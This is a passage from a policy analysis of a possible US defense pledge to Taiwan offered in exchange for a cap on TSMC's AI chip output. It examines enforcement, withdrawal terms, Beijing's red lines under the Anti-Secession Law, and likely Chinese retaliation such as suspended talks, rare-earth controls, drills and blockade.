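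Most of Washington's motive for a pledge would have to come from interests in Taiwan other than chips. In a 2026 commentary for Ketagalan Media, Tang Meng Kit quotes the administration's National Security Strategy, which attributes the attention on Taiwan partly to semiconductors, "but mostly" to the island's location. Taiwan gives access to the Second Island Chain, a line of islands farther east that includes Guam. A chip cap would not change that, so a pledge based on location could survive a cap better than one based on chips. However, the strategy contains no such pledge, and Tang argues that Washington has been sending Taiwan more weapons while deliberately withholding any guarantee.

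Washington might also get the cap without giving a pledge. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed on limits, they could threaten to deny TSMC the equipment it needs. Facing that penalty for refusing, Taipei might accept a cap in return for very little. Washington used similar pressure to end Taiwan's nuclear weapons work, but Taiwan tried again in the 1980s. A cap would need years of active help from TSMC's engineers, so it would probably work better if Taiwan had gained something from it.

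### What a price tells Beijing

A country that makes a promise in return for one government's concession may be willing to withdraw it in return for another's. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager 2026) makes this argument most fully. It uses "transactional deterrence" to mean treating economic and security commitments to Taiwan as bargains that Washington can reopen.

Messingschlager distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the harm it suffers will outweigh the gains of success. He thinks bargaining can strengthen denial by speeding up arms deliveries and pushing partners to do more for their own defense. But it weakens punishment, because an attacker who thinks a commitment is negotiable will doubt that Washington would accept heavy losses to honor it.

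He worries about small bargains made under pressure, and does not expect a single grand bargain in which Washington abandons Taiwan. China could begin a partial blockade, describe it as a customs inspection, and wait to see whether Washington offers concessions to end it. Beijing could find this worth trying if it thought pressure might bring some restraint or delay, even if it did not believe the United States would give up the island.

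A chip cap would give Beijing more to ask for. Beijing could offer to lift the blockade if Washington lowered Taiwan's quota, narrowed the list of attacks that the pledge covered, or postponed the next arms sale. Each concession might look minor next to the danger of war, but together they could leave Taiwan with most of the burden of the cap and much less of the protection.

Messingschlager's claim that American bargaining encourages such probing is plausible, but his evidence is thin. He points to China's drills around Taiwan in late December 2025, its largest up to then, and to a Chinese drone that flew over the Taiwanese-held Pratas Islands for several minutes the following January. The drills began 12 days after Washington announced $11.1 billion in arms sales, which could explain them just as well.

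Many lasting alliances have also required concessions from the protected country. Taiwan accepted limits on its use of force in 1954, and Japan and South Korea pay part of the cost of the American troops they host. Their alliances have survived repeated arguments over the amount. Such terms do less damage to an alliance when both sides settle them at the start instead of repeatedly renegotiating them.

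A firm pledge might leave Washington with less to bargain over than it has today. Xiang argues in *On Taiwan, Trump reimagines strategic ambiguity to suit his own ends* that traditional ambiguity gave presidents little room to use Taiwan as a bargaining chip, and that Trump has made room by sending mixed signals to Beijing and Taipei. A public commitment in American law would take some of that room away. On this view, the most dangerous period would be the negotiation, when everyone could see that Washington was willing to trade the pledge but no deal had been reached.

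Before the September summit, US allies in Asia feared that Trump would soften his support for Taiwan in return for Chinese purchases of American goods, The Jerusalem Post reported. President Lai had already said in May that Taiwan's sovereignty and peace in the strait must not be bargained away, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He would therefore find it awkward to open talks that put them up for negotiation.

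Messingschlager recommends that Washington say as little as possible in public about conditions and tell Beijing privately what would trigger a response. For a chip deal, this suggests putting the pledge and the cap in separate documents and leaving chips out of the pledge. Beijing would still know the two were connected, and Taiwan's legislators would have to see both, but a crisis over one document would not automatically reopen the other. He also wants to keep military crisis channels separate from tariff bargaining, and the same rule could apply to talks about the cap.

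### Penalties for exceeding the cap

The obvious way to enforce the exchange, withdrawing the pledge if Taiwan makes too many chips, is also the most dangerous. If TSMC exceeded its quota by 5 percent, Washington would have to either ignore the breach or tell Beijing that it would no longer defend Taiwan's 23 million people. Most presidents would look for an excuse to do nothing. Taipei could predict this, so the threat would not do much to enforce the cap.

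Beijing might take the threat more seriously. If it thought a breach could end the pledge, it would have a reason to accuse Taiwan of cheating, whether or not Taiwan had cheated. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, China would have its own verification program and a seat on the Executive Council. A technical dispute over how many chips had failed inspection could then become a dispute over whether the United States would still defend Taiwan.

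A supporter of the penalty could point out that a pledge would have conditions anyway, most likely including one against declaring independence. But declaring independence could itself cause the war that Washington had promised to fight, while excess chip production would not make a Chinese attack any more justified or harder to resist.

Penalties that involve only chips and trade would be easier to impose and so more credible. The agreement could reduce the next year's quota by twice the excess. If Taiwan had a quota of one million H100-equivalents and made 1.05 million, its quota for the following year would be 900,000. Washington could also suspend some of TSMC's duty-free import allowance once the semiconductor tariffs took effect. Both penalties could be scaled to the size of the breach without exposing Taiwan to attack.

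Scher and colleagues' enforcement rules would need to change. Under their draft, the council can respond to violations by requiring extra monitoring, imposing sanctions or demanding the surrender of AI hardware. As a last resort, any party may take "Protective Actions," including military strikes on AI hardware, if it has credible evidence that someone is breaking the rules to develop superintelligence. The other parties agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression, and the council reviews it only afterward.

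The draft forbids using these actions to seize territory. China could still attack a factory in Taiwan, claiming that illegal Taiwanese chips were going to a secret superintelligence project. The United States would then have promised both to defend Taiwan and to tolerate some Chinese strikes on it. A defense pledge would be close to worthless unless the agreement ruled out military enforcement against Taiwan, or at least required American consent first.

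### Leaving the deal

Washington could drop the pledge faster than TSMC could rebuild lost capacity, and the break-even condition can also account for that difference. Suppose the cap costs $20 billion a year while the deal lasts, and the loss then shrinks steadily to zero over five years. The recovery period adds $50 billion in losses, equal to 2.5 years under the cap, with no pledge in return.

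If the pledge lasted ten years, Taiwan would bear the cost for 12.5 years and be protected for ten. The net fall needed in each protected year would rise from 1 point to 1.25. If the pledge lasted only two years, Taiwan would bear the cost for 4.5, and the net fall needed would be 2.25 points. A cap that began in January 2027, with a pledge that ended when Trump left office, would be close to the two-year case.

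The withdrawal terms in Scher and colleagues' draft would make the imbalance worse. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it must remove its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. If Taiwan had to follow the same rule, it could leave only by giving up TSMC's most advanced factories. The United States could abandon the pledge without withdrawing from the AI agreement, so it would face no such penalty.

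Taiwan would want a clause that suspended the cap if the United States withdrew its pledge. People who wanted the cap because they feared advanced AI would object, since an American president could then end it by changing policy on Taiwan. A compromise might keep the cap in force after a withdrawal but require the United States to pay Taiwan a fixed sum for each remaining year.

The damage from a short-lived deal could also be smaller than the example assumes. Any capacity TSMC had diverted to other advanced chips would still be there if the cap ended, so a freeze would be easier to reverse than a halt that forced TSMC to close factories. Even if the US dropped its pledge, Taiwan would keep any weapons it had received and any stockpiles of fuel and food the two governments had built up for a blockade.

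### One pledge or yearly renewals

Washington could make the pledge permanent, or renew it each year if inspectors confirmed that Taiwan was respecting the cap. Yearly renewal limits what each side can lose. If Washington failed to renew, Taiwan would find out within a year and could stop limiting its output. If Taiwan cheated, Washington could let the pledge expire.

But renewal would bring back the penalty that Washington should avoid, because a failed inspection would let the pledge expire. It would also give Beijing a date each year on which to apply pressure. If Beijing saw a 10 percent chance that any one renewal would fail, it would see only a 59 percent chance that the pledge would survive five renewals (0.9⁵).

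That doubt might make the pledge less provocative than a permanent one. In the earlier model of Beijing's choice, a pledge can provoke an attack if it makes waiting look hopeless, and one that might expire would leave Beijing some reason to wait. Taiwan would be safer this year but have less assurance about later years, while forgoing new factories would be a lasting loss. Taipei would reasonably give up less chip output for such a pledge.

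It would be safer to take the steps before the pledge begins. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement gradually, beginning with measures that increase transparency and confidence. Applied to this exchange, the order could be:

1. Taiwan lets inspectors test their methods in TSMC's factories without limiting output. Washington releases the delayed arms package and begins detailed planning with Taipei for a blockade.
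2. Congress and Taiwan's legislature each pass the necessary laws, which take effect only when both are in place.
3. A freeze and the full pledge begin on the same day. The pledge does not depend on later inspections.
4. If the governments later agree on deeper cuts, other countries pay for them with money or access to markets.

In the first step, Taiwan would risk exposing some of its trade secrets but would not give up any production, and Washington would learn whether inspection worked before promising anything. The arms package would be evidence of American resolve, not something offered in exchange for the cap.

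Keeping the pledge separate from later inspections also lets each half of the deal follow a familiar model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that governments may have more confidence in conditions that have worked in earlier agreements. Washington has limited its defense promises before, as with South Korea in 1954, and trade penalties are a common way to enforce economic agreements. No earlier defense promise seems to have depended on how much a factory produces.

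Under the fourth step, governments that wanted deeper cuts in chip output would pay most of the cost. Washington can pledge to defend Taiwan only once, so it would have little more security to offer when it asked for a second cut. Payments can increase with the size of the cut and go to the companies and workers who lose business.

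## What the offer would risk with Beijing

A worldwide cap on AI chip output would need China's agreement as well as Taiwan's, because China makes AI chips of its own. But an American promise to defend Taiwan is one of the things Beijing least wants, so the offer could both provoke China and lead it to reject the cap.

### China's red lines

The National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) sets out when China's government may use force against Taiwan. Article 3 makes unification an internal affair, subject to "no interference by any outside forces." Article 8 provides for "non-peaceful means" under any of three conditions. None of the conditions mentions a foreign defense pledge, but Beijing could connect a pledge to each.

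| Condition in Article 8 | How Beijing could connect a pledge to it |
|---|---|
| Secessionists "cause the fact of Taiwan's secession" | A treaty with Taipei would treat Taiwan as a state |
| "Major incidents entailing Taiwan's secession" occur | American troops arrive on the island to back the pledge |
| The possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted" | Taiwan no longer has to fear an attack, so it has no reason to negotiate |

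The law permits China to use force in these cases but does not require it. The English translation uses "shall employ," but the Chinese verb, *de*, is closer to "may." The cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, make the decision and only have to report it promptly to the legislature's standing committee.

The third condition is the most worrying because it could be met even if Taipei did nothing. Kharis Templeman argues that Beijing would interpret a formal guarantee as the permanent loss of Taiwan. In legal terms, that argument concerns the third condition.

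In August 2022, China's government published *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, 2022), its first white paper on Taiwan in 22 years. In it, the government accused "some external forces" of trying to "exploit Taiwan to contain China." A deal in which Washington protected the island and helped set its chip output would fit that accusation well. The government promised to work for peaceful unification but would "not renounce the use of force," which it described as a last resort, according to Caixin's *Force Remains ‘Last Resort’ for Reunifying Taiwan, Beijing White Paper Says* (2022).

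MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, noted that the white paper ties force to red lines but leaves most of them undefined. The usual exceptions are moves toward formal independence and the occupation of Taiwan by foreign forces. This vagueness helps Beijing much as strategic ambiguity helps Washington. China could only protest a pledge without breaking its word, or it could decide that the pledge had crossed a red line.

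In Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan would lead to "clashes and even conflicts," according to the Washington Examiner's *Xi warns Trump of ‘clashes’ and ‘conflicts’ over Taiwan*. Trump reportedly moved on to the next subject, and the White House left Taiwan out of its account of the meeting. Rubio then told NBC that American policy was unchanged "as of today," according to The Citizen's *Xi tells Trump that mishandling of Taiwan could spark conflict*. In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing and avoid major disruptions," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi was speaking to a president who had promised Taiwan nothing and was holding up its weapons, so he would presumably give a stronger warning to one who promised to fight.

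### Why a pledge could look like the old alliance

In the 1970s, China set three conditions for diplomatic relations with the United States. Washington had to break relations with the government in Taipei, withdraw its troops from Taiwan and end the 1954 defense treaty. President Carter met all three. A new pledge would partly undo the third, and stationing troops on the island to make the pledge credible would undo the second. Chinese officials could argue that Washington had taken back some of the concessions it made to establish relations.

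Washington would reply that Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan but never promised to stay out of a war. A pledge to resist an attack would enforce the Taiwan Relations Act's expectation of a peaceful settlement without extending diplomatic recognition to Taiwan.

Beijing would probably point to the 1978 communiqué, quoted in the white paper, in which the United States said its people would keep "cultural, commercial, and other unofficial relations" with the people of Taiwan. A pledge to go to war for Taiwan is hard to describe as unofficial. Washington's argument that the pledge fits the communiqué would be strongest if Congress made it by amending the Taiwan Relations Act, which would not require Taipei's signature, and weakest if it were a treaty.

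Stationing US troops in Taiwan would be harder to explain to Beijing than a verbal pledge, because foreign occupation is one of the few red lines that Beijing has named. A small number of American trainers already work in Taiwan, as President Tsai confirmed in October 2021, and China has not attacked over them, but permanent bases would carry more risk. Washington could instead keep the forces behind the pledge in Japan, Guam and the Philippines, but they would then take longer to reach Taiwan, and China would have less reason to think it would have to fight them from the start.

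### Suspended talks

Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at Brookings, warned in the think tank's debate on Taiwan policy that simply declaring a new American position on defending Taiwan risked "a huge crisis." China's past conduct gives some idea of how such a crisis might develop. Milder responses are much more likely than severe ones, and Beijing could use several at once.

Beijing's first response would almost certainly be to suspend talks with Washington. On August 5, 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taipei, China canceled three sets of military talks. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. The climate talks resumed after Xi met President Biden that November, but the two leaders did not agree to restore high-level military talks until November 2023.

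In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. Arms control talks are the closest existing model for negotiations on limiting AI chips, and Beijing suspended them over sales much less provocative than a defense pledge. It may have given up little that it wanted, since it was expanding its nuclear arsenal and had little interest in limits.

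In Shenzhen, Xi praised the results of cooperation on drugs, illegal migrants and online fraud, Xinhua reported. China suspended cooperation on the first two in 2022. Xi might not want to lose those results by suspending it again, but doing so would also be a convenient way to retaliate, because Trump cares about both issues and China can stop cooperating without using force.

### Sanctions and rare earths

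On December 26, 2025, eight days after Washington announced its record arms sales to Taiwan, China sanctioned 20 American defense companies and ten executives. Most of these companies sell little in China, so the measure was largely symbolic.

Chinese limits on rare earth exports are a more serious threat. Manufacturers need these metals for strong magnets, among other things, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs. Ford shut an assembly plant in Chicago for a week that May because it ran short of magnets. In October, China announced wider controls, with special scrutiny of materials for making advanced chips, and then suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce.

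The truce is still fragile. Before the September 2026 summit, the two governments extended it by two months past its November expiry. American officials said that Chinese deliveries of rare earths were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The extension runs through January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), so China could respond to a pledge made early that month by letting the truce lapse. If new Chinese export controls then reached TSMC's suppliers, they could reduce Taiwan's chip output without any agreement, and Taipei would lose sales before its cap began.

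Japan's experience is probably the best guide to how China might retaliate. On November 7, 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. Within two weeks, China had warned its citizens not to travel to Japan and had stopped imports of Japanese seafood. In January 2026, it banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they could strengthen the Japanese military. An American pledge would go much further than Takaichi's remark, which promised nothing, though China would also have more to fear from American retaliation than from Japanese.

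### Larger drills

In August 2022, the PLA held one of China's two largest sets of drills, announcing live fire in six zones around Taiwan. Taiwan counted 11 ballistic missiles, and Japan said five landed in its exclusive economic zone. China formally ended the exercises on August 10, the day it published the white paper, Cyril Ip reported in the South China Morning Post.

"Justice Mission 2025," on December 29 and 30 of that year, was shorter but came closer to the island. Taiwan's defense ministry counted 130 Chinese military aircraft in 24 hours, 90 of which crossed the median line that once served as an informal boundary in the strait. The PLA fired 27 rockets, ten of which landed within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan's coast, and openly practiced closing off the main ports.

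A drill in response to a pledge would probably be bigger than either. The immediate danger would be an accident, such as a collision or a rocket falling on a ship, just after Washington had committed itself to respond to attacks. The lasting harm would come from Chinese forces continuing to operate closer to Taiwan after the drill. Chinese aircraft seldom crossed the median line before August 2022 but have done so routinely since. The more often the PLA operates near Taiwan, the less warning Taiwan would get if an exercise turned into an attack.

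### Quarantine or blockade

China's coast guard would enforce a quarantine by stopping and inspecting ships, and China would present this as customs enforcement. A blockade is an act of war in which the military would cut off the island. A quarantine is the harder test of a pledge because China could begin it without shooting and expand it gradually.

China has tried something similar on a very small scale. In February 2024, after two Chinese fishermen died while fleeing Taiwan's coast guard near Kinmen, Chinese officers boarded a Taiwanese sightseeing boat there and spent about half an hour checking the papers of its 11 crew and 23 passengers. The Chinese coast guard has since begun regular patrols near Kinmen. The United States did not treat the boarding as an attack, and it is hard to see how a pledge could require it to.

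The most thorough public study of a blockade is *Lights Out?* (2025), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They ran 26 war games. In 21, they fixed how far each side would escalate, from boarding ships to attacking with submarines and missiles, so that they could compare the results. In the other five, the players chose how far to escalate.

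Energy was Taiwan's main weakness. Without imports, its natural gas would last about ten days, its coal about seven weeks and its oil about 20 weeks. Convoys could bring in supplies, but many ships and lives would be lost once the two sides were shooting. Both sides also faced strong pressure to escalate in the games, and the study concluded that a blockade would not be an easy or safe option for China.

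War games cannot give the probability of a blockade, and these results depend on assumptions about weapons and repairs. The figures for fuel are firmer, and a short calculation shows what a pledge could add. Suppose that Taiwan starts with ten days of gas at normal use, that a share f of normal imports gets through, and that rationing cuts use by a share r. While use exceeds imports, the gas lasts:

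10 / (1 − r − f) days

With no imports and no rationing, that is ten days. Cutting use by 30 percent would extend it to about 14 days, and also getting half of normal imports through would extend it to 50. Getting ships through therefore matters much more than rationing, but few commercial crews would make the trip, and few insurers would cover it, without an escort. A pledge that named blockades and included escorts would address Taiwan's most urgent problem, but it would also bring American sailors face to face with Chinese ones within days.

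O'Hanlon thinks Beijing is more likely to start with a blockade or a deniable cyberattack than with an invasion. If he is right, a pledge that deterred only an invasion would leave Taiwan exposed to what Beijing would probably try first.

### An attack before the pledge has forces behind it

The 1954 treaty shows that Beijing can attack after a defense pledge is made but before it takes effect. Mao's forces began shelling Kinmen on September 3, 1954, while Taipei was seeking the treaty. On January 18, 1955, 47 days after the signing and before the treaty took effect, the PLA captured Yijiangshan, a small Nationalist-held island about 200 miles north of Taiwan.

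During the gap, China attacked an island that the treaty did not cover, but it did not attack Taiwan. The attack strengthened the American commitment. Eleven days after the landing, Eisenhower signed the resolution authorizing him to use force to protect Taiwan. In February, though, the Nationalists evacuated the nearby Dachen islands with American help, and Beijing gained the territory.

NATO's promise to Georgia turned out worse. At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, the allies declared that Georgia and Ukraine would become members, but gave no date and no protection in the meantime. Russia invaded Georgia four months later. The dispute over Georgia's breakaway regions was much older than the declaration, so nobody can say that the declaration caused the war, but it did give Moscow a reason to act before Georgia joined.

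A landing on Taiwan would be far larger than either operation, and the United States would notice if China began preparing one in the weeks after a surprise announcement. Kinmen, Matsu and the Pratas Islands are more plausible targets. McKinney and Harris fear a full invasion, but the 1955 case suggests that Beijing might first test a pledge where its wording was weakest.

### Why the cap also needs China

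If China stayed out of the cap, its factories could eventually fill much of the gap. Suppose China now makes 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and doubles its output every year while everyone else's stays flat. Its share would be 17 percent after two years and 46 percent after four. If its output grew only 30 percent a year, its share would be 13 percent after four years. The starting share and both growth rates are illustrative. Export controls on chipmaking equipment slow China down, so a cap could probably last a year or two without Beijing, but it would be very unlikely to last a decade.

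China has some reason to want a cap, because export controls already limit what Chinese companies can buy from TSMC, and a freeze at present levels would restrain their American rivals more. But accepting a matching limit on its own factories would mean giving up its effort to become self-sufficient in AI chips, and could lock in the American lead.

Compensating Taipei with a defense pledge would make Beijing's decision harder than compensating it with money, which would take nothing from China. Taipei would value the pledge because it weakens Beijing's threat to attack, so China would lose more leverage as the pledge became more valuable to Taiwan. Beijing would sign only if it valued the benefits of restraining AI more than the combined loss of chip production and leverage over Taiwan.

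China and the United States have already discussed both AI and Taiwan this year. Their officials talked about AI during trade consultations just before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the White House on September 24, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI. He then asked for caution over Taiwan "so as to lay a solid foundation" for strategic cooperation, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi did not make the AI talks conditional on Taiwan, but if careful handling of Taiwan is the foundation for cooperation, a defense pledge would weaken that foundation.

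The summit launched a formal dialogue on AI but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue on November 10. The two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

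Neither item limits any country's chips. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that Bessent had warned earlier that month that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. New American restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations by the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The dialogue could develop into negotiations on production, but its present agenda is far from that.

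At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI "under human control." He also raised Taiwan, hours after Taipei had said the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). After the September summit, Trump had told reporters, "We didn't spend a lot of time talking about Taiwan," Open Magazine reported. Even a brief exchange about Taiwan can still matter if Beijing treats it as a condition for progress on other issues.

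The incident channel might survive a quarrel over a pledge, since both governments would need it most in a crisis. But China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI cap would also need inspections and regular quota decisions, which the governments could not handle by hotline. If China suspended the talks for 15 months, as it did with military talks, the two governments would miss at least one annual quota decision.

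Each way of ordering the pledge and the cap has a drawback. If Washington gave the pledge first, Beijing might refuse to discuss chips. If China signed the cap first and then learned of the pledge, it could claim that Washington had deceived it and stop complying. Telling Beijing about both before either took effect would be safest, but it would also give Beijing the most time to pressure Taipei.

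### The opposite trade

Washington could try to get Beijing to limit its AI chips by offering to do less for Taiwan. It might cancel arms sales, say that it "opposes" independence, or rule out intervention. Beijing is the government whose cooperation is hardest to get, and concessions on Taiwan are what it values most.

In 2015, the political scientist Charles Glaser proposed a "grand bargain" in the journal *International Security* in which the United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept the long-term American military role in East Asia. Glaser thought this could remove the most likely cause of a war between the two countries. In a similar bargain, the United States would seek concessions on AI chips instead.

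US administrations have made milder versions of this trade. Ivan Kanapathy, a former National Security Council official, wrote in the Brookings debate that George W. Bush's administration withheld weapons and cabinet-level visits from Taiwan while it sought Chinese help on trade and counterterrorism. President Obama largely continued the policy while seeking agreements on climate and nuclear proliferation. Kanapathy thinks deterrence eroded in return for "vague and unkept promises." This is one side's account, and China did support the Paris climate agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But China could keep its gains in the military balance after those agreements weakened or collapsed.

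A trade over chips would have the same weakness. If China later exceeded its limit, Washington could resume arms sales, but Taiwan would not get back the years it had gone without them. Inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories, and Beijing could restrict them more easily than Taipei could restrict inspectors in Taiwan. Beijing could also accept American concessions in stages and keep asking for more.

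Taipei would still have to accept the cap, and it would also be less safe. In the earlier break-even example, the cap cost $20 billion a year and a war cost $2 trillion, so a pledge that lowered the yearly chance of war by one percentage point exactly offset the cost of the cap. If weaker American support raised the chance by one point instead, Taiwan would lose $20 billion a year from the cap and another $20 billion in expected war costs (0.01 × $2 trillion), or $40 billion a year in total.

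The case for the opposite trade is that it might make war less likely by giving Beijing more hope of winning Taiwan without fighting. Kavanagh makes a related argument for ruling out intervention. If she were right, the extra risk to Taiwan would be smaller than one point, or even negative. But Taiwan would bear the risk that she was wrong, without having had a say. Its government would also have to help inspect and limit TSMC after learning that Washington had traded away its security. Taipei could hardly refuse American pressure altogether, but it could cooperate slowly.

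Some deals would combine both trades, much as Reagan did in 1982 with the third communiqué and the Six Assurances. A modern version might pair a defense pledge with limits on American troops and visits. That would partly satisfy both governments, but 40 years later they would probably still be arguing over its meaning, as they are over the communiqué's.

### Softer forms of pledge

Washington could reduce some of these risks by changing what it promised or how it made the promise, but each change would also make the pledge less valuable to Taipei.

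| Form of pledge | Risk it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|
| Private assurance | Sanctions and drills that Beijing feels obliged to order in public |
| Unprovoked attack only | A war that Taipei starts by declaring independence |
| Restated one-China policy | The appearance of a restored alliance |
| Economic penalties stated in advance | An attack before American forces are ready |
| Definite about some attacks, vague about others | Escalation from a quarantine or a small clash |

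A secret promise can help leaders back down or accept something they could not accept in public. In October 1962, President Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments kept the promise secret for years. Washington could likewise tell Xi privately that it would defend Taiwan, so that he would not have to respond in public.

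Kennedy's secret lasted because very few people knew it. Taiwan's legislators would want to see this promise before they voted on the cap, so it would probably leak. Beijing would then have to respond anyway, with an added grievance. Even old private assurances can cause trouble when they become public. Rorry Daniels, another participant in the Brookings debate, listed the 2020 release of the Six Assurances among the changes that had eroded American neutrality on Taiwan's status.

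Limiting the pledge to unprovoked attacks would partly address China's Anti-Secession Law, which sets three conditions for using force. If Taipei met the first by declaring independence, the United States would have no obligation to defend it. The second is less clear, because the law does not define a "major incident" and Beijing could apply the term to a constitutional amendment or a visit by an American official. Under the third, China could decide that peaceful unification had become impossible and attack even though Taipei had done nothing new. Washington would have to call that attack unprovoked, while Beijing would call it lawful. A pledge is most likely to trigger this third condition, where the limit helps least. Even if the pledge named the acts that would void it, Washington should keep the final say on whether Taiwan had provoked an attack, or China could cancel the pledge by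 claiming provocation.

Washington would probably restate the one-China policy in any version of the deal. Trump again told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" independence, according to Xinhua, so restating the policy would require no new concession.

Saying that Washington "does not support" Taiwan's independence might not gain much either, since Beijing wants the word "oppose." Kanapathy calls attempts to reassure China about US intentions "misguided and fruitless," because Chinese leaders cannot separate support for Taiwan's democracy from support for its independence. He also thinks that repeating "does not support" makes people in Taiwan suspect a deal with Beijing. He may be too pessimistic about China, which has asked for such statements for decades and presumably values them. But suspicion in Taiwan would matter a lot while Washington was asking Taipei to limit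 its AI chip output.

Like Bonnie Glaser, O'Hanlon wants Washington to be vague about whether it would go to war but clear about the other consequences. He wants it to tell Beijing that a concerted attempt to force Taiwan into unification would end their economic relationship, and to ask its allies to make the same threat. He considers this a more believable response to a blockade that had killed few people than military action that could kill tens of thousands. It would also look less like the old alliance, because Washington would not be promising to fight.

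The threat would need preparation. As a rule of thumb, O'Hanlon suggests the United States and its friends should not depend on China for more than 25 to 50 percent of any critical good, depending on how quickly they could find another supplier. For refined rare earths, the figure is about 90 percent, and China could retaliate where it would do the most damage. The other three participants also had doubts. Kanapathy believes Beijing already expects to lose its American trade in a war and is preparing for it. Daniels thinks the threat would strengthen Chinese hawks who want more self-sufficiency. Thomas Hanson, a former American diplomat, pointed out that India and others declined to join the sanctions on Russia.

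For Taipei, the larger problem is that economic penalties would not bring in gas during a blockade or sink an invasion fleet. Taipei might accept them in return for inspections or a short freeze on chip output, but probably not for a cut.

The last option is to be definite about some attacks and vague about others. Washington could promise to respond with force to an invasion of the main island and to keep food and fuel moving in a blockade, but leave open what it would do about an attack on Kinmen, a cyberattack or the boarding of a single ship. American leaders would then not have to choose between starting a war over a small incident and breaking their word.

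But China could use the list to see what it might safely try. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defense perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. Historians disagree about whether the speech influenced the decision, which depended heavily on Stalin's approval. China's capture of Yijiangshan in 1955 is a clearer example, because the US and Taiwan had already signed a defense treaty that did not cover the island. Beijing might respond to a partial pledge by taking a small island that the pledge left out, and Washington would then have to explain why its promise to defend the rest still held.
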